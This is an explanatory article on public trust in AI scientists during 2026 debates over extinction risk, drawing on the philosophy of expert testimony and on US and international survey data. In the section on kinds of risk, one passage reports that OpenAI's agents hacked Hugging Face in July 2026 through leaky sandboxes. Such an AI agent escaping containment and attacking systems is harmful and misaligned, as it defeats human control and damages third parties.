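# Public trust in scientists in debates over AI risk

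## What it means to trust a scientist about AI

Public trust in AI scientists is the willingness of people outside the field to believe what researchers say about AI when they can't check it themselves. Philosophers have studied this kind of reliance for decades, mostly using doctors and physicists as examples, and psychologists and survey researchers have developed ways to measure it. It matters for AI because some researchers warn that the technology could cause human extinction, while others with equally good credentials see no such danger.

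In the autumn of 2026, two opposing expert views on whether AI might wipe out humanity made the news within a month. In September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that those who develop AI sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, which works on making AI systems do what people intend, backed the claim and put the chance above 10 percent within ten years, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*. Three weeks later, Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work that underlies today's AI, took the opposite view. He is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, according to Forlini (2026) in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. Readers of both stories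 cannot inspect the companies' models and would probably not know what to look for, so they have to decide whose word to take, if anyone's.

### Believing what one cannot check

Many philosophers have held that a rational person thinks independently, and that a belief taken on authority is a poor substitute for one backed by evidence. Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that nobody can meet this standard, and that anyone who tried would end up with worse beliefs.

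Suppose an expert, A, has researched a claim p and so has evidence for it. A layperson, B, has none, and may lack the training to gather any or even to follow A's reasons. B can still have good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p, because B can find out that A has carried out a long and serious inquiry. B's reasons are evidence about A and add nothing to the case for p itself. Hardwig still counts B's belief in p as rational, because otherwise we would have to accept the absurd conclusion that people become less rational as their society learns more, since each of them can check a smaller share of what it knows.

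Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, who measured about 300,000 events to isolate 47. No author could have done the experiment alone, and many would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the article.

The argument has limits that matter a good deal for AI. A layperson may reasonably refuse to defer if the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is giving in to pressure from colleagues. Such charges count for less among scientists, because they can test a biased colleague's argument directly, whereas a layperson has to consider motive. LeCun made such a charge when he told Forlini that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push". Listeners can make the same charge against LeCun, who has an AI company of his own. Neither charge proves much until someone shows how the motive distorted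 the testimony.

Hardwig concedes that when experts disagree, a layperson who cannot rank them must suspend belief or admit to choosing on some nonrational basis. Later philosophers have been more hopeful that novices can choose rationally between experts. Hardwig also holds that an expert's view deserves deference only where sustained inquiry makes it more likely to be right than an outsider's. Years of cardiology plainly meet this condition for questions about hearts, but it is much less clear that years of work on present AI systems meet it for the question of human extinction within a decade.

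### Competence, honesty and goodwill

Because laypeople have to judge the expert instead of the claim, psychologists have asked what people look for in an expert. Aristotle thought that a persuasive speaker needed practical intelligence, a virtuous character and good will. Modern researchers have arrived at nearly the same list, usually called expertise, integrity and benevolence. People ask whether the expert knows the subject, tells the truth and keeps to the standards of research, and cares about those who will live with the consequences.

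Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme (2015), in *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age*, tested whether people keep these qualities apart. They gave 137 volunteers a short blog post about neurology and six descriptions of people who might have written it, each description strikingly good or bad in one respect. The volunteers rated every author on all three qualities. These are the average ratings on a seven-point scale, where higher is better:

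| Possible author | Competence | Honesty | Goodwill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical student, three semesters in | 3.80 | 4.62 | 4.45 |
| Internationally recognised professor | 6.37 | 4.99 | 5.01 |
| Researcher who reportedly withheld contrary findings | 4.75 | 2.40 | 2.51 |
| Researcher who pledges to publish all data for checking | 5.90 | 5.93 | 5.79 |
| Researcher accused of rushing out a drug for profit | 4.74 | 2.41 | 1.88 |
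| Researcher who wants science to help patients | 5.91 | 5.67 | 5.87 |

The volunteers rated the professor as only slightly more honest than the student. They gave the researcher who hid results low ratings for both honesty and goodwill, and a competence rating more than a point below that of the researcher who shared data. So they distinguished quite sharply between knowledge and character, but much less between honesty and goodwill. People may well judge a speaker on AI the same way, and listeners who suspect a financial motive will probably start to doubt the facts as well.

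Real people can also have some of these qualities without the others. Coxon told an interviewer that he had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from talking up the company's value. That is decent evidence that he is sincere, but not that he can forecast what AI will do by 2030. His three years of research went into pretraining, the first large stage of building a model, which takes a different skill from prediction. Coxon's post, as reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), also said that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while voicing fear elsewhere. If he is right, some competent and well-meaning people are giving the public less than the whole truth, perhaps because they don't want to sound mad. Conversely, an engineer might report every test result accurately without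 caring much what the system does to anybody.

People rate scientists in general higher on some of these qualities than on others. Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, surveyed 71,922 people and found that 78 percent thought scientists were qualified to do high-impact research. Only 57 percent thought most scientists were honest, and 56 percent thought most were concerned about people's well-being. Openness, a fourth quality that some researchers add, was rated lowest, with 42 percent believing that scientists pay attention to others' views.

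### Trust that fits the person trusted

Higher figures like these are not necessarily better. In the talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill calls more trust "a stupid aim". The people who handed their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff trusted him a great deal. O'Neill argues that we should aim to trust the trustworthy and refuse to trust the rest, which philosophers call warranted trust.

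Irzik and Kurtulmus (2019), in *What Is Epistemic Public Trust in Science?*, give the idea an exact form. A member of the public has warranted trust in a scientist about a claim only if:

1. the scientist believes the claim and communicates it truthfully, accurately and in full;
2. the person treats the scientist's word as a strong reason to believe the claim, though one that other reasons could defeat;
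3. the claim comes out of reliable research by the scientist;
4. the person relies on the scientist because of good reasons to think the research reliable and the communication honest.

People can therefore misplace their trust through no fault of their own. In 1998 the gastroenterologist Andrew Wakefield suggested in *The Lancet*, based on twelve patients, that the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella could lead to autism. A parent who believed this had reasonable grounds, because the claim came from a doctor at a major teaching hospital and appeared in one of the world's leading medical journals. But the research was unreliable, and investigators later found that Wakefield had manipulated the data and concealed conflicts of interest, including a patent application for a new measles vaccine. The parent's trust met or nearly met the fourth condition but failed the first and third.

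Distrust can also be reasonable. In the Tuskegee experiments, American doctors misled their Black subjects, and Irzik and Kurtulmus accept that this history may justify African Americans in demanding more evidence of honesty from medical researchers than other people do. Learning more about medicine would not remove that reason, which is a problem for the "deficit model", the view that people distrust a science mainly because they know too little about it. Avitabile and Demichelis (2024) say experts should also make it easier for laypeople to inquire further.

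The third condition is hard to meet in the AI debate. Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent is a personal estimate with no established method behind it. Anyone who treats it as a measured probability trusts it too much, but it is good evidence that a senior safety researcher is seriously alarmed, because Hubinger is the authority on his own alarm.

Irzik and Kurtulmus also describe a stronger relation, "enhanced" trust, which depends on how scientists handle the chance of error. Scientists have to decide how much evidence they need before announcing a danger. A scientist who announces it too soon may raise a false alarm, while waiting too long lets people come to harm. Enhanced trust requires scientists to weigh these two errors as the public would, and the public to have reason to think that they do. They compare two honest and capable teaching assistants who each report a student for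 cheating. One dreads accusing an innocent student, and the other dreads letting a cheat go. A professor who shares the first assistant's worry will act more readily on that assistant's report.

Some of the disagreement over extinction may be about which mistake is worse rather than about the facts. One researcher may speak up on thin evidence because nobody could reverse the catastrophe. Another may look at the same evidence and worry more about the harm a false alarm does. LeCun calls the warnings "incredibly destructive", in part because they frighten people. An audience that hears only the conclusions cannot tell which kind of disagreement it is hearing.

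### Who is speaking, and about what

The label "AI scientist" covers people in very different positions. Yoshua Bengio is a university professor who warns of "huge dangers". *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (CBS News, 2026) describes him as the most cited scientist alive. Coxon was a company researcher who helped build the models. Hubinger is a safety researcher at a company. Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, used to head safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

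Some executives also have a research past. Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Christiano, as Chivers (2026) noted in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. LeCun fits several of these descriptions, as a prizewinning researcher, a former chief AI scientist at Meta and the founder of a company. Someone who answers a survey question about "AI scientists" may be picturing any of these people, or a film character, and the answer will not show which.

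Surveys and news reports also conflate trust in AI scientists, AI companies and AI systems, which can differ. A person might rely on a chatbot every day, think the company that makes it is reckless, and believe the company's own safety researchers when they say it is. O'Neill suggests answering "Do you trust them?" with "To do what?" She might trust a schoolteacher to teach a class to read but not to drive the school minibus.

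"AI risk" also covers several different things. Some people misuse AI to commit fraud or break into computer networks. Some systems fail in ordinary use, for example by giving bad medical advice or unfairly turning down job applicants. Systems that work exactly as intended can still cause job loss. Loss of control means that AI systems act against the wishes of the people who run them, and those people cannot stop them. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future, which either misuse or loss of control might cause. Researchers can count frauds and lost jobs, but they have no past cases of extinction caused by AI to study. These risks also call for different expertise, and training language models doesn't make someone an expert on unemployment.

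Many apparent contradictions between experts shrink once the specific risk is named. Chivers reports that Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, in July 2026, LeCun blamed the "sandboxes", the closed environments meant to contain them, which he called "leaky and horribly designed". He regards such incidents as wholly preventable. So he and Christiano disagree about whether people will be able to keep such systems contained, and a headline saying that one fears AI and the other doesn't would leave out most of that difference.

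### Which public, and what a survey can show

"The public" is also a loose term. It may mean survey respondents, whom pollsters choose to represent a whole population, though many have given AI little thought. It may mean an affected group, such as illustrators who are losing commissions or patients whose hospital uses AI to decide who sees a doctor first. Or it may mean organised campaigners, who usually know more than the average respondent and hold firmer views. A company cannot learn what most people think just by meeting with campaigners, and the overall results of a poll can hide the views of the few people who are harmed.

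Surveys supply most of the evidence on public trust, and their value depends first on who answered. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection, for instance because the pollster draws addresses at random. A convenience sample consists of whoever was easy to reach. Hendriks and colleagues recruited volunteers by email and through notices on websites, including a student committee's. The volunteers were 26 years old on average, and three quarters were women. Such a sample is good enough for testing whether people can tell competence from honesty, but not for estimating what share of a country trusts neurologists. Cologna and colleagues used quota samples, which fall between the two types. They set targets for particular groups, then weighted the answers to match each country's mix of age, gender and education. This weighting cannot correct for other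 differences between people who fill in online questionnaires and the rest of the population.

For a simple random sample, the margin of error on a percentage is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share giving an answer, written as a decimal, and n is the number of respondents. With 1,000 respondents and an even split, the margin is 3 points either way, and about 95 in 100 such samples would fall within that distance of the true figure. With 312 respondents, the smallest national sample in the 68-country study's trust results, it would be 5.5 points. The margin on the difference between two polls of 1,000 is more than 4 points, so a rise in trust from 50 to 53 percent may be due to chance alone. The formula covers only random sampling error, not errors from refusals or misunderstood questions, and strictly it does not apply to convenience or quota samples.

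The wording of a survey question can change the result by more than chance does. Cologna and colleagues asked about "scientists" because "science" might bring to mind a method, an institution or a person, and they gave respondents a definition of both words. The answer options matter too, because people who do not call scientists honest may not call them dishonest either. In this survey, 57 percent called most scientists honest, 31 percent chose the midpoint and 11 percent called them dishonest. People can also think scientists expert and honest and still ignore their advice. *Perceptions of science, science communication, and climate change attitudes in 68 countries* (2025) reports that the same project therefore asked separate questions about how far people would let scientists guide their own choices.

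A survey of trust cannot establish that the trust is warranted. O'Neill argues in a Gresham College lecture, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, that people often distrust trustworthy people and believe untrustworthy ones, so polls of their attitudes are not useful evidence about who deserves trust. A high rating for AI scientists would show that people believe them, but whether people should believe them would depend on the scientists.

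## How the public rates AI scientists against other scientists

Americans trust AI scientists far less than they trust scientists in general. In February 2024 the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,555 adults how much they trusted various groups to act in the best interest of "people like you". Only 12 percent trusted AI scientists a lot or a great deal, compared with 36 percent for scientists in general and 41 percent for medical scientists, according to the centre's *Annenberg survey finds public perceptions of scientists credibility slips*. The full results, in the centre's *ASK Trust in Science Surveys 2023* (2024), place AI scientists below religious leaders (17 percent) and journalists (16 percent) but above business leaders (5 percent).

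One question cannot show why people rate AI scientists as they do. They may doubt that AI scientists are competent or honest, or they may dislike the technology itself. The same centre has a longer set of questions that helps separate these possibilities.

### Trust in scientists in general

The size of the gap depends partly on how the public rates other scientists. *Americans' confidence in scientists* (Kikuchi, 2026) describes a Pew Research Center survey in which 77 percent of US adults had at least a fair amount of confidence that scientists act in the public's best interests, down from 87 percent in April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Most of the fall came from Republicans and people who lean Republican. *The Surprising Truth About Trust in Science* (Pearson, 2026) reports that confidence in this group dropped from 85 percent in 2020 to 65 percent in 2025, while among Democrats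 it went from 91 to 90 percent.

Some of this divide may have opened without anyone changing their mind about science. The political scientist James Druckman told Pearson that religious people, who have long trusted science less, have moved towards the Republicans, while graduates, who trust it more, have moved towards the Democrats. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who directs the Annenberg centre, added that confidence in other institutions fell similarly. Pew found that confidence in police officers, business leaders and elected officials fell between 2020 and 2023.

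Outside the United States, the best evidence is the 68-country survey by Cologna and colleagues. They combined 12 questions about competence, integrity, benevolence and openness into one score, which averaged 3.62 out of 5. The United States ranked in the top third. Scores were relatively high in Nigeria and Kenya and low in Russia and Kazakhstan. Niels Mede, who co-led the study, suggested to Pearson that people in some countries may think well of scientists because they compare scientists with governments they regard as corrupt. People on the right trusted scientists less in Canada, Brazil, Italy and the United Kingdom. In other countries, including Indonesia and Malaysia, either people on the left trusted scientists less or there was no link between political leaning and trust.

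Cologna and colleagues asked about scientists in general between November 2022 and August 2023, when most people had little experience with chatbots. Their results therefore can't show how people around the world rate AI scientists. All the ratings of AI scientists in the rest of this section come from the United States.

Public ratings of scientists in general have also fallen in Annenberg's surveys. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *ASAPH W28 Compare Perceptions of Scientists Working on Vaccines to other Scientists* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who agreed that scientists are trustworthy fell from 67 percent in February 2023 to 52 percent in February 2025, and was 55 percent a year later. The share who called them competent fell from 77 to 66 percent and then held steady. If the gap between AI scientists and other scientists closes, it could therefore be because ratings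 of other scientists fell.

### Thirteen questions about a field

*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) used a scale called Factors Assessing Science's Self-Presentation (FASS) to find out which qualities people think AI scientists lack. The scale has 13 items covering five factors: credibility, prudence, lack of bias, self-correction and benefit. People rate their agreement with ten statements from 1 to 5. For the three self-correction items, they rate how often something happens, from 1 ("rarely") to 5 ("often").

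The respondents came from a probability panel of US adults. In November 2023 the pollsters asked half of the panel about climate scientists and the other half about scientists in general. In February 2024 those who had rated scientists in general rated AI scientists, and the others rated scientists in general. That gave 767 ratings of climate scientists and 779 of AI scientists. A February 2025 wave of 1,716 people again covered AI scientists and scientists in general. Each person rated only one kind of scientist on this scale at a time, so lower ratings for AI scientists could not come from a side-by-side comparison.

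These are average scores out of 5, and a higher score is more favorable to the scientists in every row. The last column is the 2025 score for science in general minus the 2025 score for AI.

| Item | Climate 2023 | AI 2024 | AI 2025 | Science 2025 | Gap 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Credibility** | | | | | |
| Are competent | 3.83 | 3.55 | 3.65 | 3.91 | 0.26 |
| Are trustworthy | 3.62 | 2.99 | 2.97 | 3.56 | 0.59 |
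| Share my values | 3.31 | 2.65 | 2.67 | 3.19 | 0.52 |
| **Prudence (reversed)** | | | | | |
| Feel superior to others | 3.05 | 2.69 | 2.70 | 2.75 | 0.05 |
| Science creates unintended consequences | 2.99 | 2.26 | 2.33 | 2.85 | 0.52 |
| Cut corners to get grants and publish | 3.12 | 2.70 | 2.80 | 2.91 | 0.11 |
| **Lack of bias** | | | | | |
| Give unbiased conclusions | 3.31 | 2.76 | 2.79 | 3.24 | 0.45 |
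| Overcome human and political biases | 3.08 | 2.72 | 2.77 | 3.19 | 0.42 |
| **Benefit** | | | | | |
| Findings benefit the country | 3.50 | 3.30 | 3.37 | 3.87 | 0.50 |
| Findings benefit people like me | 3.29 | 3.15 | 3.34 | 3.88 | 0.54 |
| **Self-correction** | | | | | |
| Peer review catches mistakes | 3.22 | 3.15 | 3.22 | 3.37 | 0.15 |
| Take responsibility for mistakes | 2.90 | 2.76 | 2.85 | 2.96 | 0.11 |
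| Act to prevent further fraud | 3.19 | 3.07 | 3.11 | 3.17 | 0.06 |

A low score in the table's prudence rows means that many people think AI science has bad side effects. The statements in these rows are criticisms, and the published answers show that the researchers reversed the scores so that agreement lowers them. In 2024, 59 percent agreed that AI science "creates unintended consequences and replaces older problems with new ones", and 9 percent disagreed. The answers in the Annenberg Public Policy Center results average about 3.6 when scored by agreement and about 2.4 when reversed. The reversed average is close to the 2.26 in the table.

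Walter and colleagues print a figure of 0.03 or 0.04 beside nearly every average and label it a standard deviation. It must be a standard error, which measures how much an average would vary from one sample to the next, because individual answers on a five-point scale vary by far more than 0.04. The difference between two averages would then have a standard error of roughly 0.05, so the gaps of 0.05 on feeling superior and 0.06 on fraud could easily be chance. The gap in trustworthiness is more than ten times its standard error.

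People rated AI scientists lower on the scale as a whole than climate scientists and scientists in general in both years. Ratings of the other two groups did not differ significantly from each other.

### What people doubt about AI scientists

Americans on average still think AI scientists are competent. Competence was the highest of the 13 AI scores in both years. In 2025, the gap with science in general was more than twice as large for trustworthiness as for competence, and twice as large for shared values. This suggests that Americans doubt AI scientists' intentions and caution more than their ability.

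A survey of other occupations fits this. Gligorić, van Kleef and Rutjens (2024), in *How social evaluations shape trust in 45 types of scientists*, had 2,780 Americans each rate four occupations on seven-point scales. Computer scientists, the nearest occupation to AI scientists on the list, came tenth out of 45 for competence, with 6.26. They came fourth from the bottom for morality, with 5.24, and second from the bottom for warmth, where only economists did worse. Morality also had the closest link to trust, with a correlation of 0.64 compared with 0.53 for competence. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two ratings rise together perfectly, and 0 that they have no linear relation.)

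Yet the same people did trust computer scientists, rating them 5.05 out of 7 on average, well above the midpoint and about the same as climatologists. The two surveys used different scales, and Gligorić and colleagues recruited from an online platform, so the results can't be compared precisely. Still, something about AI itself probably lowers trust in AI scientists, since their association with computing seems unlikely to explain all of their poor rating.

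In their abstract, Walter and colleagues describe the item on unintended consequences as driving the difference between AI scientists and the others. It is AI scientists' lowest score in both years, and it shows the largest gap with science in general in 2024 and with climate science, though only narrowly in each case. In the 2025 comparison with science in general, however, the gaps in trustworthiness (0.59) and personal benefit (0.54) are larger than the gap in unintended consequences (0.52). It would be more accurate to say that people rate AI scientists lower on several items, including unintended consequences.

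The item about AI creating new problems refers to the science rather than the people who do it, so someone can agree with it and still think AI researchers are careful and decent. The other two prudence items are about the scientists themselves and show almost no gap. Americans think AI scientists are hardly more arrogant than other scientists, and hardly more willing to cut corners for a grant. The evidence that people find AI researchers personally reckless is therefore fairly weak. There is stronger evidence that people doubt whether AI researchers serve the public's interests. AI scientists score low on trustworthiness and shared values, and only 12 percent of respondents strongly trust them to act in the interest of people like themselves.

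Shared values are more than a matter of liking, because they bear on what Irzik and Kurtulmus call enhanced trust. If only 15 percent of Americans agree that AI scientists share their values, as Annenberg found in 2024, few of them are likely to assume that AI scientists weigh false alarms against missed dangers as they would themselves. (The survey item says nothing about errors, and people may have been thinking of religion or politics.)

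The public has not made up its mind against AI scientists. In 2024, 59 percent of respondents agreed that scientists in general are trustworthy, 13 percent disagreed, and 27 percent neither agreed nor disagreed. For AI scientists, 28 percent agreed, 27 percent disagreed, and 45 percent neither agreed nor disagreed. The 18-point rise in neutral answers accounts for more than half of the 31-point gap in agreement. Some of the neutral respondents have probably weighed the matter and come out in the middle, but many must never have thought about AI scientists before the survey.

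Low prudence is also partly a problem for science as a whole. In Annenberg's February 2026 wave, prudence was the least favourable of the five factors for both scientists in general and vaccine scientists, though vaccine scientists did slightly better on it than scientists in general. "Scientists need to ask why they are perceived as lower on prudence," Patrick Jamieson, who helped create the scale, told the Annenberg Public Policy Center.

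Familiarity has not yet made people trust AI scientists more. Their overall rating did not change significantly between 2024 and 2025. Belief that their findings benefit "people like me" rose significantly, from 3.15 to 3.34, but ratings of their trustworthiness did not change. We would expect this pattern if people found the products more useful without thinking better of those who make them. Walter and colleagues argue from the flat overall rating that the public's unease is more than a passing panic about a new technology. Two surveys a year apart are weak evidence for this, since panics over earlier technologies often lasted longer than a year.

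### Whether politics shapes the ratings

Liberals rated climate scientists 1.32 points higher than conservatives did on the five-point FASS scale. For science in general, the difference was 0.85 in both 2024 and 2025. It was smaller for AI scientists, and fell from 0.48 in 2024 to 0.28 in 2025.

Ideology accounted for 31 percent of the variation in people's ratings of climate scientists, 17 percent for scientists in general in 2025, and 2 percent for AI scientists. Knowing that an American is conservative therefore helps a good deal in guessing what that person thinks of climate scientists, but hardly at all in guessing what they think of AI scientists.

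Media habits and ideology together accounted for 49 percent of the variation in ratings of climate scientists, 38 percent for scientists in general in 2025 and 7 percent for AI scientists. People who followed Fox News more rated climate scientists and scientists in general lower, but by 2025 following Fox News had no clear connection with ratings of AI scientists. The only media habits still linked to ratings of AI scientists in 2025 were following centrist outlets and using social media, and both were associated with slightly higher ones.

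AI "has not been politicized in the U.S., at least not yet," Dror Walter said in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*. This is a fair reading of the numbers, but they could also mean that many people have no settled view of AI scientists, in which case nothing would predict their answers very well. The large share of people who neither agreed nor disagreed suggests this. Such opinions can become partisan quickly once politicians give people a reason to take sides, whereas a considered view that both parties hold would be harder to change.

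It is unclear whether the weak tie to politics has lasted into 2026. Annenberg's February 2026 wave covered vaccine scientists and scientists in general but not AI scientists. Two other Annenberg surveys that year asked about AI itself, and their results are in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The parties differ a lot on some questions and very little on others:

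| View, June to July 2026 | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 69% | 54% |
| AI will harm the environment over ten years | 58% | 37% |
| AI will harm jobs over ten years | 66% | 50% |
| AI will harm privacy and data security over ten years | 74% | 65% |
| AI's overall impact on the US will be negative | 41% | 36% |

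The last difference is small enough to be chance. The larger ones concern regulation, the environment and jobs, on which the parties disagreed long before ChatGPT. The parties differ much less in their overall view of AI than on AI policy and what AI will do to jobs and the environment. Most Republicans still want more regulation of AI. The share who do rose from 53 percent in the spring to 58 percent in the summer, though that rise could be chance. Neither survey shows whether Republicans' and Democrats' views of the scientists have diverged.

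*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes AI in general as an issue that has not polarised, based on a University of Wisconsin-Madison survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025. But it also notes partisan differences in trust that scientists keep the public's interests in mind. If that is right, AI scientists could acquire a partisan reputation simply because people come to see them as they see other scientists.

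### What the ratings predict about research funding

Walter and colleagues tested whether trust affects support for federal research funding. In 2025 the five FASS factors and ideology together accounted for 20 percent of the variation in support for funding AI research, down from 31 percent the year before. The 2025 figures were 46 percent for science in general and 61 percent for climate science. Ideology on its own made no detectable difference to support for AI funding.

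Support for AI funding was most strongly associated with the perceived benefits of AI science. Among people who gave the same answers on everything else, those who rated the benefits one standard deviation higher (a measure of how widely answers spread) tended to be 0.31 standard deviations more supportive of funding. The equivalent figures were 0.16 for credibility and 0.12 for prudence. Views about bias and self-correction were not clearly associated with support. These are correlations, and people who already favour AI funding may give AI scientists better ratings for that reason.

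These results leave four fifths of the variation unexplained. One likely reason is that support for federal funding doesn't measure trust well in this field. Companies pay for much of the research on AI, so someone who admires AI scientists could see no need for public funding, while someone who distrusts company research could want the government to fund an alternative.

In the Wisconsin survey, Eom and colleagues found that 61 percent of adults at least somewhat supported research that involves AI, 52 percent supported industry funding for it, and 47 percent supported federal funding, which 32 percent opposed. They also broke the results down by party, age and education, but several of those tables show the same figures for research and federal funding, so the overall totals are safer to rely on.

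Despite that support, many people were worried about AI. About 49 percent thought it would be mostly or very risky for society, while 24 percent thought so for themselves. About a quarter expected it to be mostly or very beneficial to society, and about the same share expected that for themselves. Seventy percent thought that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended consequences, in line with Annenberg's finding. But the Wisconsin researchers also asked about valuable unintended outcomes, and 52 percent expected those. More people thought AI would improve life for the average person (45 percent) than worsen it (35 percent).

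Few Americans seem to want AI research to stop, although the Annenberg item on unintended consequences, read alone, might suggest that most do. In the Wisconsin survey, only 27 percent agreed that creating AI is wrong whatever its benefits, and 50 percent disagreed. Many people apparently expect AI research to cause problems but still want it to continue, perhaps because they also expect benefits from it.

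### What trust predicts about regulation

The most detailed evidence on regulation comes from *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025), which analysed a survey of 1,099 US adults from the summer of 2023. It measured trust in government, AI companies and AI systems separately, and compared each with two kinds of support for regulation. The first was support for slowing AI development, for instance through public campaigns or government rules. The second was support for banning smarter-than-human AI, data centres large enough to train it, and sentient AI.

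People who trusted AI systems more were less supportive of slowing AI down and of bans. Each additional standard deviation of trust in the systems was associated with 0.37 standard deviations less support for slowing down and 0.39 less for bans. Trust in AI companies was also associated with less support, but the differences were smaller, at 0.27 for slowing down and 0.11 for bans. People who trusted government more were more supportive of both policies, by 0.23 for slowing down and 0.20 for bans.

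On its own, trust in government had practically no correlation with support for either kind of regulation. People who trust the government also tend to trust AI companies and AI systems, and those two kinds of trust go with opposition to restrictions. Trust in government is linked to support for regulation only when comparing people with the same levels of trust in AI companies and systems. This gives little reason to expect that a government could win support for AI rules just by becoming more popular.

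Perceived risk mattered more than any kind of trust. Bullock and colleagues asked people whether AI might harm them, other Americans and future generations, and whether it was likely to cause human extinction. Each standard deviation increase in perceived risk was associated with 0.49 more support for slowing AI down and 0.59 more for bans. Adding perceived risk to the analysis raised the share of variation explained from 20–28 percent to 46 percent. It also roughly halved the effects of trust in AI systems, and trust in companies no longer predicted opposition to bans. Part of what looks like trust may therefore be a belief that the technology is safe.

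Bullock and colleagues did not measure trust in AI scientists. The closest they came was to ask whether "the creators of large language models" put safety over profits, and they counted the answers towards trust in companies. Trust in scientists need not affect support for regulation in the same way, because its effect depends on what the scientists say. Someone who believes LeCun's reassurances about extinction has less reason to want a ban on advanced AI, while someone who believes Bengio's warnings has more. If a survey averaged their answers, trust in AI scientists might appear to have no effect on support for regulation, even if both people had changed their minds because they trusted a scientist.

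## What company ties do to a scientist's credibility

Most Americans have little or no trust in the people who run AI companies. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 3 percent of adults had a lot of trust in these leaders, 21 percent had some, 29 percent had not so much, and 45 percent had none. Many researchers who speak about AI risk work at these companies or used to, so listeners have to decide how far to extend that distrust to the researchers.

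### Companies, governments and universities

Young adults are about as wary when pollsters ask about tech leaders by name. The news channel CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab asked 1,088 people whether they trusted nine prominent tech leaders to act responsibly. Lahiri's *AI has failed to win people's trust* reports that a majority distrusted each of them, from 65 percent for Satya Nadella of Microsoft to 81 percent for Alex Karp of Palantir. According to TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* (2026), the respondents were all aged 18 to 34, so the figures do not describe adults in general.

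About 75 percent distrusted Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and roughly the same share distrusted Sundar Pichai of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Amodei has talked about the dangers of AI much more than Pichai, but that does not seem to have made this age group trust him much more. According to Common Dreams, Amodei's explanation is that Americans always suspect big tech companies of "cooking up some new way to screw them over".

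Three in five people in Britain say they don't like the big AI companies, according to Hale's (2026) *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that tobacco and gambling firms were far more unpopular.

Trust in AI companies has also become partisan in the United States, though ratings of AI scientists were not partisan as of early 2025. Axios (2026) reported that Republicans in its annual poll of company reputations were significantly more likely than Democrats to trust most AI companies. OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. If people judge company scientists by their employers, this divide could spread to the scientists.

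Americans' distrust of AI companies has not led them to trust their government to regulate AI. Only 31 percent trust it to do so responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed, compared with a global average of 54 percent and 81 percent in Singapore, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Yet more Americans expect federal regulation not to go far enough (41 percent) than expect it to go too far (27 percent).

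Independent oversight is much more popular. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. TechRound reported that in British polling by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, 89 percent wanted an independent regulator with enforcement powers. But in the CNBC poll, only 36 percent of young Americans thought an independent expert body should set the rules for AI. People may agree much less about who should provide independent oversight than about whether to have it.

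Campus Technology's *Who Do We Trust to Develop and Manage AI?* reports that Zhang and Dafoe (2019) found 50 percent of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers to develop AI, compared with 49 percent for the US military and 44 percent for tech companies. Facebook came last among the companies, with 18 percent. University researchers led tech companies by only 6 points, so even then the public did not trust academics much more than companies. The survey predates ChatGPT and covered companies rather than their leaders, so it can't show how far trust has fallen since.

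### Where the researchers work

People who prefer to hear from university scientists now have fewer to choose from at the frontier of the field. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023), in *The growing influence of industry in AI research*, found that 21 percent of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2004 and almost 70 percent in 2020. Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11 percent in 2010 to 96 percent in 2021. Stanford's 2025 AI Index, using a broader measure, put industry's share of notable new models at nearly 90 percent in 2024, up from 60 percent a year earlier. Universities remained the top source of highly cited research, but they build very few of the systems that people are worried about.

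Training a leading model takes more computing power than a university can buy, so academics mostly study models that companies have already released. They don't see companies' internal tests of unreleased models, which revealed some of the most alarming behaviour of 2026.

Company researchers also have far more money at stake than most scientists. Nolan (2026) writes in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Anthropic was preparing in September 2026 to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was reportedly aiming for more than $1 trillion. Employees who own shares may gain or lose a fortune depending on what investors think of AI.

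A scientist who works for an AI company has a conflict of interest in debates over AI risk, meaning that a private interest could sway their judgement on a matter where other people rely on it. The conflict exists whether or not the interest sways them. Academics can have one too, if a company funds their laboratory, gives them computing time or may offer them a job.

### How people react to a disclosed interest

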